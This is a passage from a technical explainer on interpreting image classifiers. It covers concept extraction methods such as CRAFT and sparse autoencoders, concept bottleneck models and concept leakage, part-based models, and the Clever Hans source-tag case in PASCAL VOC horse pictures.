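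$$\min_{W \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - S\,W^{\top} \rVert^2$$

Methods that discover concepts without a list learn both *S* and *W*, and someone has to name the concepts afterwards. Here each vector has a name from the start, and the classifier is unchanged, whereas concept bottleneck models have to make their decisions through named concepts. On 500 ImageNet classes, the rebuilt activations led to the same predictions as the originals. Restoring the top-ranked concepts recovered the prediction more efficiently than the best method with unnamed concepts did (0.973 against 0.952), but removing them damaged it somewhat less (0.902 against 0.939).

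These results are good, but they don't test whether the words describe the vectors correctly. For a new photograph, the method fits the vectors to the activations without using CLIP again, so if "maple neck" overlapped with guitarists' hands in the training pictures, its vector may respond to hands. The percentages shown to users measure how much each concept helps to rebuild the activations, not how much it contributes to the class score.

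## Finding concepts first and naming them afterwards

An explanation built from a list of concepts can't include evidence that nobody thought to list, such as ski pants for the label "shovel". Looking for recurring patterns in the activations first and naming them afterwards can reveal such evidence. But it adds the risks that the extraction method partly creates the pattern and that the name doesn't fit it.

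### How CRAFT explains a shovel

CRAFT is the method that Fel and colleagues used on the network that labelled an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". It finds concepts for one output label at a time:

1. Collect pictures that the network labels "shovel", whether or not the label is right. Using only correct predictions could hide the biases that cause mistakes.
2. Cut crops from these pictures, enlarge them to full size and record one layer's activations for each crop. An older method, ACE, cut out segments and filled in the rest with a fixed value, which can distort the activations. Crops are safer because many networks see crops during training.
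3. Find a small set of concept vectors that can rebuild the activations of all the crops.
4. Look at the crops that contain most of each concept and give it a name.

The third step uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). Let *A* be a table with one row per crop and one column per unit. NMF looks for two smaller tables, *U* and *V*, that solve

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; V \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U V^{\top} \rVert^2$$

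Each column of *V* is a concept vector, and each row of *U* shows how much of each concept is in one crop. Neither table may contain negative numbers, so concepts can add up but not cancel out, which tends to produce recognisable parts. For "chain saw", the concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

To explain a new photograph, CRAFT keeps *V* fixed and finds the mix of its vectors that best rebuilds the photograph's activations. These vectors come from pictures labelled "shovel", so CRAFT can only rebuild the astronaut photograph's activations from concepts found in those pictures. The name "ski pants" therefore describes the crops associated with the vector, not the spacesuit, which produced similar activations.

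Some vectors make no sense to people because the last layers of a classifier tend to merge different things that belong to the same class. CRAFT splits such a concept into sub-concepts by taking the 10% of crops where it is strongest and repeating the factorization in an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues tested this by asking people to find the odd one out among five crops. Non-experts succeeded 61% of the time with the original concepts and 67% with the sub-concepts. Experts improved from 70% to 75%, a difference that could be due to chance.

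The amounts in *U* show how much of a concept the activations contain, but the class score may not depend on it. CRAFT therefore multiplies each amount by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the score *Y*. It does this many times and computes the total Sobol index for each concept:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{m_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{m_i}(Y \mid m_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

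Here $m_i$ is the multiplier for concept *i* and $m_{\sim i}$ denotes the multipliers for all the others. The index is the share of the score's variation that remains, on average, when only concept *i* can vary, so it includes interactions with other concepts. If "dirt" adds 3 points to the shovel score and "ski pants" adds 1, with no interaction, their variances are in the ratio 9 to 1. Their indices are therefore 0.9 and 0.1, although dirt supplies only 75% of the points. If dirt lowered the score by 3 instead, its index would still be 0.9. The index is useful for ranking concepts by influence, but it doesn't give a concept's share of the score or show whether the concept counts for or against the label.

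CRAFT's explanations helped people in some tasks. In one test, people studied a classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for new pictures. For a biased husky-or-wolf classifier, their accuracy in the third session was 95.5% with CRAFT, 84.1% with Grad-CAM and 62.9% without explanations. For a classifier that confused two kinds of fox, their accuracy in that session was 49.4% with CRAFT and 58.8% without explanations, and none of the other methods tested improved on having no explanation either.

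### Three ways to extract concepts

NMF is only one way to rebuild activations from a few vectors. ACE uses K-means, which sorts activations into clusters and takes each cluster's centre as a concept. Other methods use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds directions at right angles to one another along which the activations vary most. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that all three methods solve the same problem under different constraints. They compared them on ten ImageNet classes. These are the results for the last layer of a ResNet-50:

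| Method | Rebuilding error | Share of amounts that are zero | Difference between subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

The last column compares concept vectors extracted from different subsets of the pictures, and lower figures mean more similar vectors. PCA reconstructs the activations best, as a theorem guarantees, but its concepts are the least stable. It can also miss a dog's head if every picture in the class has one, because the head then causes no variation. K-means is stable but allows only one concept per crop, so it cannot represent a crop with both a blade and a hand. NMF is a reasonable compromise, and people find its concepts easier to understand than PCA's, according to *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020).

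Fel, Boutin and colleagues also treat concept importance as ordinary attribution, with concepts in place of pixels. In the layer before the output, this has a simple answer. If the activations are approximately $\sum_i u_i v_i$, and *w* and *b* are the weights and bias for a label, the score is approximately

$$s \approx \sum_i u_i\,(v_i \cdot w) + b$$

Each term in the sum is one concept's contribution. Integrated gradients and three other methods provably rank concepts in the best possible order for tests that delete or add concepts one by one. This result is unsurprising, because removing the largest terms first shrinks a sum fastest. The guarantee also covers only the rebuilt activations, and their error of 0.57 relative to the originals is large.

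Because contributions were calculated for each picture, the pictures could be grouped by the evidence behind their labels. For "espresso", the groups were foam and bubbles, latte art, transparent cups with black liquid, cup handles and, most often, the coffee in the cup. For "zucchini", they were zucchini in a vegetable garden, the flower, slices, the spotted skin and stacked zucchini. The classifier can thus reach the label "zucchini" in several ways, which a single list of important concepts for the class would not show.

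The groups also help explain errors. Peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of pictures of lemons. The network labelled an orange "lemon" because of its peel, and a cathedral roof "lemon" because of its wedge shape. When the main evidence was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time.

### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT extracts a few concepts for each label. A sparse autoencoder can extract thousands that apply to all labels. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained one on a vision transformer from CLIP, turning 768 activations per image patch into 24,576 features. For activations *a*, the feature values *f* and the rebuilt activations $\hat a$ are

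$$f = \max\big(0,\; W_{enc}(a - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{dec}\, f + b_{dec}$$

Training adjusts the weights *W* and constants *b* to minimise

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations. The second penalises large feature values and pushes most of them to zero, so only a few features are active for any one patch. A larger λ makes the features sparser but the reconstruction less accurate. Each column $d_i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the concept direction of one feature.

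These directions allow a direct experiment. To suppress feature *i*, Stevens and colleagues lower its value from $f_i$ to $f_i'$, rebuild the activations and add back the original rebuilding error. The errors cancel, so the new activations are

$$a' = a + (f_i' - f_i)\, d_i$$

Nothing changes except along the chosen direction, and an imperfect autoencoder does no other damage.

They selected the wing in a photograph of a blue jay and found that other pictures that strongly activated the same feature showed blue feathers. Suppressing the feature changed the predicted label to "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without blue plumage. This is good evidence that the feature influenced the prediction, and the new label fits the name "blue feathers". But suppressing a feature for jays in general might also change the label to a similar bird. Suppressing the feature in photographs of other blue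 birds would help to separate the two explanations.

Sparse autoencoders can also split a single neuron's mixed responses into separate features. In InceptionV1, where Gorton recovered the missing curve detectors, one neuron responded to boundaries, most strongly to those with fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary feature and a fur-boundary feature. Another neuron, which earlier researchers could not categorise, split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex edge patterns. Gorton presents these as early examples, not a systematic survey. Results can be mixed. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) found features for recognisable aircraft parts, but also polysemantic features that were only roughly located in the picture.

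### Single neurons compared with other directions

An explanation may need many neurons to capture what a few directions can, whether or not superposition is the reason. Suppose 100 neurons always rise and fall together by equal amounts. A single direction captures all of their variation, while an explanation based on individual neurons needs 80 of them to capture 80% of it.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, compared principal components with neurons in AlexNet's first fully connected layer. They found that 42 principal components accounted for 80% of the variance in the activations, while accounting for the same share with neurons required the 2,782 with the highest variance. PCA chooses directions to capture as much variance as possible, so it could not have needed more components than neurons,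 but the size of the gap shows how many neurons vary together.

A direction can have high variance without the network using it, so the ablation results are more important. In most of AlexNet's layers, Dey and colleagues found that removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of highest-variance neurons. They also showed 22 people two rows of pictures for each component or neuron, one ordered along its direction and one shuffled. In every layer, people identified the ordered row more accurately on average for components than for neurons.

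*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence about people's understanding. Its three experiments, with 481 participants, tested whether people could recognise the common pattern in the pictures that most strongly activate a direction and find it in new ones. Participants did better with extracted directions than with neurons in both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers.

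This is consistent with the network dissection result on random rotations, because neurons can be much easier to name than random mixtures of neurons but still harder to name than well-chosen mixtures.

### Why a beagle and not a foxhound

*Contrastive Concept Importance*, from July 2026, uses extracted concepts to explain why a network prefers one label to another. It divides the margin between two class scores among ten NMF concepts from the layer before the output. The published formula uses integrated gradients with a baseline in which every concept is absent. Since the last layer is linear, the margin between labels *c* and *d* can be written out in full:

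$$s_c - s_d = \sum_i u_i\, v_i \cdot (w_c - w_d) + (b_c - b_d) + e \cdot (w_c - w_d)$$

Each term in the sum is one concept's contribution to the margin. A positive contribution favours *c* and a negative one favours *d*. The part of the activations that cannot be rebuilt from the concepts is *e*, and the final term is the unexplained part of the margin.

One example compares "beagle" with "English foxhound", using concepts extracted from pictures labelled "beagle". Concept 9 was important for the beagle score but mattered much less for the margin between the two scores, because it also raised the foxhound score. Concept 2 strongly favoured the foxhound, even though it came from the beagle pictures. A ranking for "beagle" alone would not show this. When the alternative was a Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed the network confuses with beagles less often, more of the concepts clearly favoured the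 beagle.

Across 202 pairs of labels, removing the top two concepts in the contrastive ranking moved the margin in the expected direction more than removing two random ones. The advantage over the ordinary single-label ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the other label. *Contrastive Concept Importance* advises caution about the size of the contributions because NMF loses information when it rebuilds the activations, but their signs and order are more reliable.

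Some of the selected concepts also had broad effects. Removing the top two concepts for beagle and foxhound changed the evidence for dogs in general as well as the margin between the breeds. The method also identifies concepts only by number, so it can measure what concept 2 does but doesn't provide the right word for it.

### When the method shapes the concept

Different sets of concepts can reconstruct the same activations perfectly. Suppose two crops have activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), and a label has weights (3, 1) and no bias. NMF can use either (2, 1) and (1, 2) or (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the two concept vectors. Both solutions have zero error and no negative numbers. The second crop scores 5 either way, but all 5 points are attributed to one concept in the first solution and split 3 to 2 in the second. PCA would instead return the direction (1, −1), along which the two crops differ.

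Fel and colleagues acknowledge that NMF generally has no unique solution. The standard procedure improves *U* and *V* in turn until it stops making progress, so the result can depend on the starting point. The stability test is reassuring because NMF found fairly similar concepts in different subsets, but this similarity could also reflect a bias in NMF itself.

A sparse autoencoder's penalty on total feature value can also create a concept by merging two that occur together. For example, manes and hooves might always appear together, each adding 1 to a different activation. If all feature directions must have length 1, separate features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a total value of 2, while a merged feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds the activations equally well with a value of 1.41. Training therefore favours the merged feature, even if later layers use manes and hooves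 separately.

Gorton found a real case in which the penalty mattered. A neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations split into a feature for each orientation and a third for both. As Gorton raised the penalty, the double-curve feature weakened and the other two grew stronger. The double-curve feature therefore looks like a product of the training settings, and the number of features counted in InceptionV1 would depend on the size of the penalty.

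Suppressing a direction does not solve this problem, because it shows only that the score depends on that direction, not that the network uses it as a separate concept. In the two-crop example, removing either (1, 2) or (0, 1) lowers the second crop's score, because both directions overlap with the label's weights.

Comparing methods on known concepts is more informative. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, built a set of edge filters that differed in frequency, angle and phase. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent patterns, recovered all three properties, while PCA recovered two and NMF none. NMF is therefore not the best choice everywhere, despite its good results on ImageNet classes. It allows only non-negative numbers, which suits parts that are present or absent, but probably not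 properties such as phase, where the two ends of the scale are opposites.

### When the name does not fit

An autoencoder can have more than 100,000 features, too many for people to name by hand. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), the most common solution is to give a language model the pictures or texts that activate a feature and ask it what they have in common. The model's answer depends on which examples it receives.

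Stevens and colleagues looked for a "Brazil" feature in DINOv2, a vision model trained without text. They found one that responded to their Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most were of lamps. The name would have seemed right if they had checked only the Brazilian pictures. In CLIP, they found a better candidate, which responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag.

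The images that activate a neuron most strongly are not enough on their own either. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that the inputs behind a neuron's weaker activations are often very different from those behind its strongest. Gorton therefore examined examples from ten levels of activation for each feature.

TEXTER, a 2026 method by Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, tries to name only the evidence behind a particular prediction. For a photograph of a cat, an older method called Text-To-Concept matched the network's overall representation of the picture with text and returned "cushions". TEXTER returned "whisker spots". It works as follows:

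1. Integrated gradients selects the six units that contribute most to the predicted label.
2. Feature visualization generates an artificial picture that strongly activates all six.
3. A learned linear mapping converts the network's activations for this picture into a CLIP embedding.
4. The method compares this embedding with 130 descriptions and returns the closest ones. A language model writes 100 of these from the label, and a vision-language model writes 30 after seeing the photograph.

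For vision transformers, the units in the first step need to be features from a sparse autoencoder. When Yamauchi and colleagues used a standard vision transformer's own units, the model gave only 11% of the artificial pictures the same label as the original photograph, compared with 99% when they used autoencoder features. ResNet-50 did not need the autoencoder, which lowered its figure from 92% to 83%.

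Choosing the units before the words is an improvement, because a cushion may dominate the photograph without contributing to "cat". But "whisker spots" may be the wrong description. The artificial picture shows one way to activate the six units, which may differ from what activated them in the photograph. Feature visualization may also add whiskers that aren't needed to activate the units, as it did for unit 4e:55. And if none of the 130 descriptions fits, TEXTER still returns the closest ones.

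Yamauchi and colleagues scored the descriptions by comparing them with the artificial pictures TEXTER generates. For ResNet-50, the average CLIP similarity was 0.227 for TEXTER, 0.207 for Text-To-Concept and 0.205 for descriptions picked at random. This score was bound to favor TEXTER, which chooses its descriptions using almost the same similarity measure, while Text-To-Concept never uses the artificial pictures. A fairer way to test "whisker spots" would be to cover the spots in real photographs of cats, then cover an equally large patch of plain fur instead, and compare how far the six units' activations and the cat score fall in each case.

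## Classifiers built to decide through named concepts

Developers can also build the names into the classifier from the start, instead of training an ordinary network and looking for words afterwards. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a network to predict a list of named concepts from the picture, and then to predict the output label from those concept scores alone:

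$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

Here *x* is the picture, *g* is a deep network with one output per concept, and *f* turns the concept scores into a label. The concept layer is a bottleneck because nothing else about the picture reaches *f*. In their bird classifier, *f* is a single linear layer, so the class score for species *y* is

$$s_y = \sum_i w_{y,i}\,\hat c_i + b_y$$

As in the horse detector, this sum is exact, but here people chose the concept names before training, and training penalised each score for being wrong about its concept.

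The bird pictures come from CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and the concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colours and beak shapes. The original attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with the majority vote within each species. If annotators had marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph got the label "black wings".

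There are three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training teaches *f* with the true concept labels and *g* separately.
- Sequential training teaches *g* first, then teaches *f* with *g*'s predictions, mistakes included.
- Joint training teaches both at once by minimising

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big)$$

The first term penalises wrong species and the second penalises wrong concepts. For the birds, λ was 0.01.

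| Training | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The concept error for the ordinary network was measured with linear detectors trained afterwards on its activations. Joint training lowers species accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points, but it lets the species labels influence what the concept scores represent.

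### Correcting a concept by hand

A person who disagrees with a concept score can replace it and let *f* compute a new answer. Suppose "red wing" has a score of −2 and a weight of 1.2 for some species, so it contributes −2.4. If someone sees a red wing and changes the score to 3, the contribution becomes 3.6 and the species score rises by 6.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the dataset's own labels. They corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and only when the body part was visible. Accuracy on birds improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. The independently trained model benefited most, because its *f* had learned from true concept values. On knee X-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3, correcting two of ten clinical concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

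The ordinary joint bird model, the most accurate of the three, did not benefit from corrections to its concepts. One difficulty is that its *f* takes unbounded scores, so no fixed number means "yes". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of each score for "yes" and the 5th for "no". A joint model that passed on probabilities instead of unbounded scores responded better to corrections, but its species error was 22.4%. A joint X-ray model trained with little weight on the concepts got slightly worse when given the true ones, so its scores must have measured something other than the concepts they were named after.

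### Concept lists without human labels

Few datasets have concept labels. Label-free versions get the concepts from a language model and the training scores from CLIP, much as CLIP-based methods do when they label units. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, add locations:

1. GPT lists important features of each class, things commonly seen around it and broader categories it belongs to. A filter removes concepts that are too long, too similar to a class or another concept, or missing from the training pictures.
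2. A program draws a red circle at each point of a 7 × 7 grid on every training picture. CLIP scores how well each concept fits the circled picture, which gives a rough map of where the concept appears.
3. A linear layer learns to turn an existing network's feature maps into matching concept maps.
4. The method pools each map into one number, and a final linear layer predicts the label from these numbers.

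The final layer is usually sparse, meaning most of its weights are zero, so each label depends on only a few concepts. The table compares the accuracy of these classifiers with that of the original networks and two earlier methods without maps.

| Model | Final layer | CUB birds | Places365 scenes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original network | sparse | 75.96% | 38.46% | 74.35% |
| Post-hoc CBM | sparse | 59.60% | – | – |
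| Label-Free CBM | sparse | 74.31% | 43.68% | 71.95% |
| Benou and Riklin Raviv | sparse | 74.35% | 46.73% | 75.32% |
| original network | full | 76.70% | 48.56% | 76.13% |
| Benou and Riklin Raviv | full | 76.21% | 49.38% | 76.26% |

These classifiers are now almost as accurate as ordinary ones, but this is weaker evidence for the concepts than it seems. The ImageNet model has 4,741 concepts, while the last layer of a ResNet-50 has only 2,048 units. A linear map from 2,048 numbers to 4,741 can preserve all the information, so a final layer that uses every concept could do about as well even if the concept names were shuffled.

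Even with a sparse layer, the explanation shown to a user can leave out most of the score. For a picture labelled "crate", the top three concepts contributed 1.79 (a wooden board), 0.79 (pallets) and 0.72 (a cargo), while all the others contributed 6.22, about 65% of the score.

The maps help to diagnose errors. When the model labelled a traffic light "parking meter", they showed that it had detected mostly sign-related concepts at the lights. Raising "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that region corrected the label. However, both concepts had positive weights for "traffic light", so raising them was bound to increase that label's score. A still photograph also cannot show the ability to change color.

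### Concept leakage

A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which is called concept leakage. Suppose a network gives "red wing" a score of 0.9 for one red-winged species and 0.8 for another. A reader would take both scores to mean that the wing is red, but *f* can use the difference to tell the species apart.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training X-ray models with a single concept each. Predicting the arthritis grade from the true value of one concept gave typical errors of 0.59 to 0.80. Joint models with one concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, nearly as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten. Their single concept score evidently carried much more information than the concept itself. Sequential models were about as accurate as predictions from the true concept,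 which suggested that leakage came from joint training.

Concept scores can carry information beyond their named concepts even without joint training, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their task was to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true concept values were always "no" and predictions from them could not beat guessing. They first trained the concept part without the odd-or-even labels. A second network then predicted odd or even from its scores with 69% accuracy. This was possible because the scores depend on how closely a digit resembles a 4 or a 5, which differs between, say, a 9 and a 0.

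They then replaced the concepts with meaningless ones. Each random concept was a random flat boundary through the space of pixel values, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The table shows accuracy at telling odd from even on the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7:

| Random concepts | Yes-or-no values | Continuous scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

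High accuracy through a bottleneck is therefore not evidence that the concepts are relevant. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding the scores to yes or no brought accuracy with uninformative concepts back down to about 50%. This remedy can fail, though, because enough yes-or-no answers can also identify a picture, as the middle column shows.

### Where the bird accuracy comes from

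The majority vote on CUB created another route for leakage. All photographs of a species have the same 112 labels, so a network could recognise the species first and then report its usual attributes. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the shared labels agree with the annotators' marks for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model that matched those marks would therefore have a concept error of about 18% against the shared labels, whereas Koh and colleagues reported 3% to 4%. Some of the disagreement is annotator error, but many attributes are hidden in a given photograph.

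Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the individual marks without the pictures. The best identified 37.5% of the birds, while concept bottleneck models often exceed 70%. The 37.5% figure isn't a strict upper limit, because the marks are noisy and a picture can show gradations that a yes-or-no mark leaves out.

To find the source of the extra accuracy, they limited how much of the picture each concept score could depend on. They then froze the scores and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from them.

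| Evidence available to each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| whole picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| patches 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| patches 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| patches 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| patches 33 pixels wide, joint training | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Most of the species information came from outside a small patch. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because changing the patch size also meant changing the network. In the last row, joint training made the scores more useful for identifying species but much less accurate as measures of their own concepts.

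Using small patches did not ensure that a score was based on the right body part. With the shared labels, the strongest patch was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the network often used the head to predict the body, wings and tail. With labels for individual photographs, the figure fell to 59% for head concepts and rose to 46% for body concepts, but it was still only 8% for tails and 4% for legs. These results partly support the warning in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) against judging these models only on datasets with inaccurate concept labels.

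Margeloiu and colleagues had seen the same problem in saliency maps, where "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird and "leg color" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that different concepts often had similar maps. Saliency maps can be wrong, as Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge, so blurring the body part is a more direct test. Saralajew and colleagues ran this test on a concept embedding model, a popular variant that gives *f* a list of numbers for each concept as well as showing a score. Blurring the part that a concept referred to lowered that concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it changed the predicted species 19.4% of the time, and the concept scores showed almost no reason for the change.

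### Measuring leakage, and living with it

The standard measures use mutual information, written *I*, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $C_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat C_i$ its predicted score and *Y* the output label, there is leakage about the label when

$$I(\hat C_i;\, Y) > I(C_i;\, Y)$$

A second measure compares how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much their true values do. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports label leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so low leakage does not show that the concepts explain the prediction.

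One remedy is to penalise extra information during training. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that this lowered leakage scores, even with many concepts removed, and that accuracy also rose.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage is a mistake because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, a model with very little leakage was right 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3%, and people could still correct its concepts. Its training had penalized wrong answers given after all the concepts were replaced with their true values.

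Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models, and on average 4.3 of the five matched. This suggests that both models use the named concepts in similar ways. But 500 small weights can add up to a large contribution, and the unnamed units presumably account for most of the 26-point gain. An explanation of such a model should report the total contribution of the unnamed units as a remainder.

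People rarely correct every concept, and Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, show that partial corrections can do harm. They trained bird models with 50 concepts and Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, then corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. In 91.2% of the orders, the average loss was at some point higher than before any correction. They added a penalty for each correction that makes the loss worse:

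$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S\cup\{i\}} - \ell_S)\big]$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the loss after correcting the concepts in set *S*, and *i* is the next concept. The share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%. The harm was usually small, since the worst increase in loss averaged 0.0054 before the new penalty and 0.0004 after it. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%.

### Parts that borrow from the rest of the picture

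Some classifiers divide a picture into parts and report how much evidence each part supplied. Many now use vision transformers, whose attention heads let every patch of the picture take in information from every other patch. After a few layers, the numbers stored for a patch showing a bird's wing may also contain information about the bird's head.

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured this by running each explained region through the network with all the other patches removed. They also retrained each classifier's last layers under this restriction. These are the accuracies on CUB:

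| Method | Original | Regions isolated | Retrained in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

As with ablation, some of the sharp drop in accuracy in the middle column may come from putting the network in an unfamiliar state. PDiscoFormer recovered most of its accuracy after retraining, so its parts contained enough evidence, but the network had not relied on it before retraining. SOP, which already processed groups of features separately, lost little accuracy.

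A second test replaced a part's pixels with the picture's average colour. The classifiers based on parts or typical examples still assigned the missing part 66% to 86% of its original evidence, so that evidence must have come mostly from elsewhere.

Tomczyk and colleagues' own model, IsoPartFormer, finds six parts without human labels and encodes each one separately. It also encodes each of the 15 possible pairs, so that evidence from a combination of parts goes to the pair and not to either part. For class *c*, part *k* contributes

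$$z_c^{(k)} = s\, w_k\,\big(\cos(f_k, P_{ck}) - 1\big)$$

where $f_k$ describes the part, $P_{ck}$ is a learned example of that part for the class, $w_k$ is the part's share of the object's area and *s* is a learned scale. Pairs have a similar formula, and the class score is the sum of all the terms. No term can be positive, because a perfect match gives zero, so the explanation compares each term with its average for the next three classes. With *s* = 10 and a head that covers 30% of the bird, a similarity of 0.9 gives −0.3. If the rivals average 0.6, they get −1.2, and the head contributes 0.9 to the lead.

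Isolation lowered accuracy on CUB only slightly, from 92.6% when the same design used full attention to 91.9%. The model beat every retrained rival on 10 of 11 datasets. Its main version uses a larger network than the rivals, but a version similar in size to the larger rivals still scored 90.7% on CUB. The rank correlation between the contribution attributed to a part and the effect of removing it was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other methods. In a pilot study, 33 people used the explanations to pick the true species from four candidates. They were right 43.4% of the time, compared with 40.4% for Grad-CAM, a difference too small to mean much.

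The guarantee that each term uses only its own pixels doesn't hold exactly, because $w_k$ depends on the size of the whole object. Other regions can also affect where a part's boundary falls, because the model finds the parts by comparing features across the picture. The parts have no names, so the explanation shows each one beside similar parts from training pictures, and readers have to decide what they have in common.

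### Exact arithmetic on the wrong scores

In an extreme case, a concept bottleneck model could recognise a cardinal by its head and then look up the 112 attributes of cardinals. With CUB's labels, which are shared by all images of a species, its concept accuracy would be perfect whenever it got the species right. If leaves hid the wings in a photograph, the model might still report that "red wing" contributed 2.1 to the cardinal score. Removing the concept would lower the score by exactly that amount, even though the model had inferred the red wing from the bird's head.

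As with the mane unit's activation, the exact sum does not explain how the earlier layers, here *g*, produced the score. If a person notices that the wings are hidden and changes "red wing" to "no", the concept will match the photograph better, but a correct answer could become wrong.

Computing the score from only the wing pixels would expose this error, because the score could no longer depend on the head. It would not show that the score represents redness, since those pixels also contain the wing's shape and feather pattern.

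## Telling the object from its surroundings

A model can base its score for "red wing" on the bird's head, and its score for "horse" on something outside the horse. The answer is still right when the horse appears in its usual surroundings, as it does in most photographs. Researchers can tell whether a score depends on the object or its surroundings by locating the evidence in the image, or by removing one of the two and measuring how the score changes.

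### The source tag in the horse pictures

The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a convolutional network with an older design, the Fisher vector classifier. The older classifier describes small patches by the edges in them, summarises the patches in eight areas of the picture, and adds up the summaries with learned weights. For "horse", its average precision was 80.45% and the network's was 81.60%, so the benchmark results gave no sign of a problem. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.)

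Using LRP to divide each "horse" score among the pixels revealed the problem. In one photograph, the network's relevance was on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's was mostly in the lower left corner, on a small tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and these pictures came from the same horse-themed website. The tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

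Lapuschkin and colleagues then erased the tag from a horse picture. The older classifier no longer reported a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. The older classifier also reported a horse in a picture of a sports car on a meadow, but only after they pasted the tag onto it.

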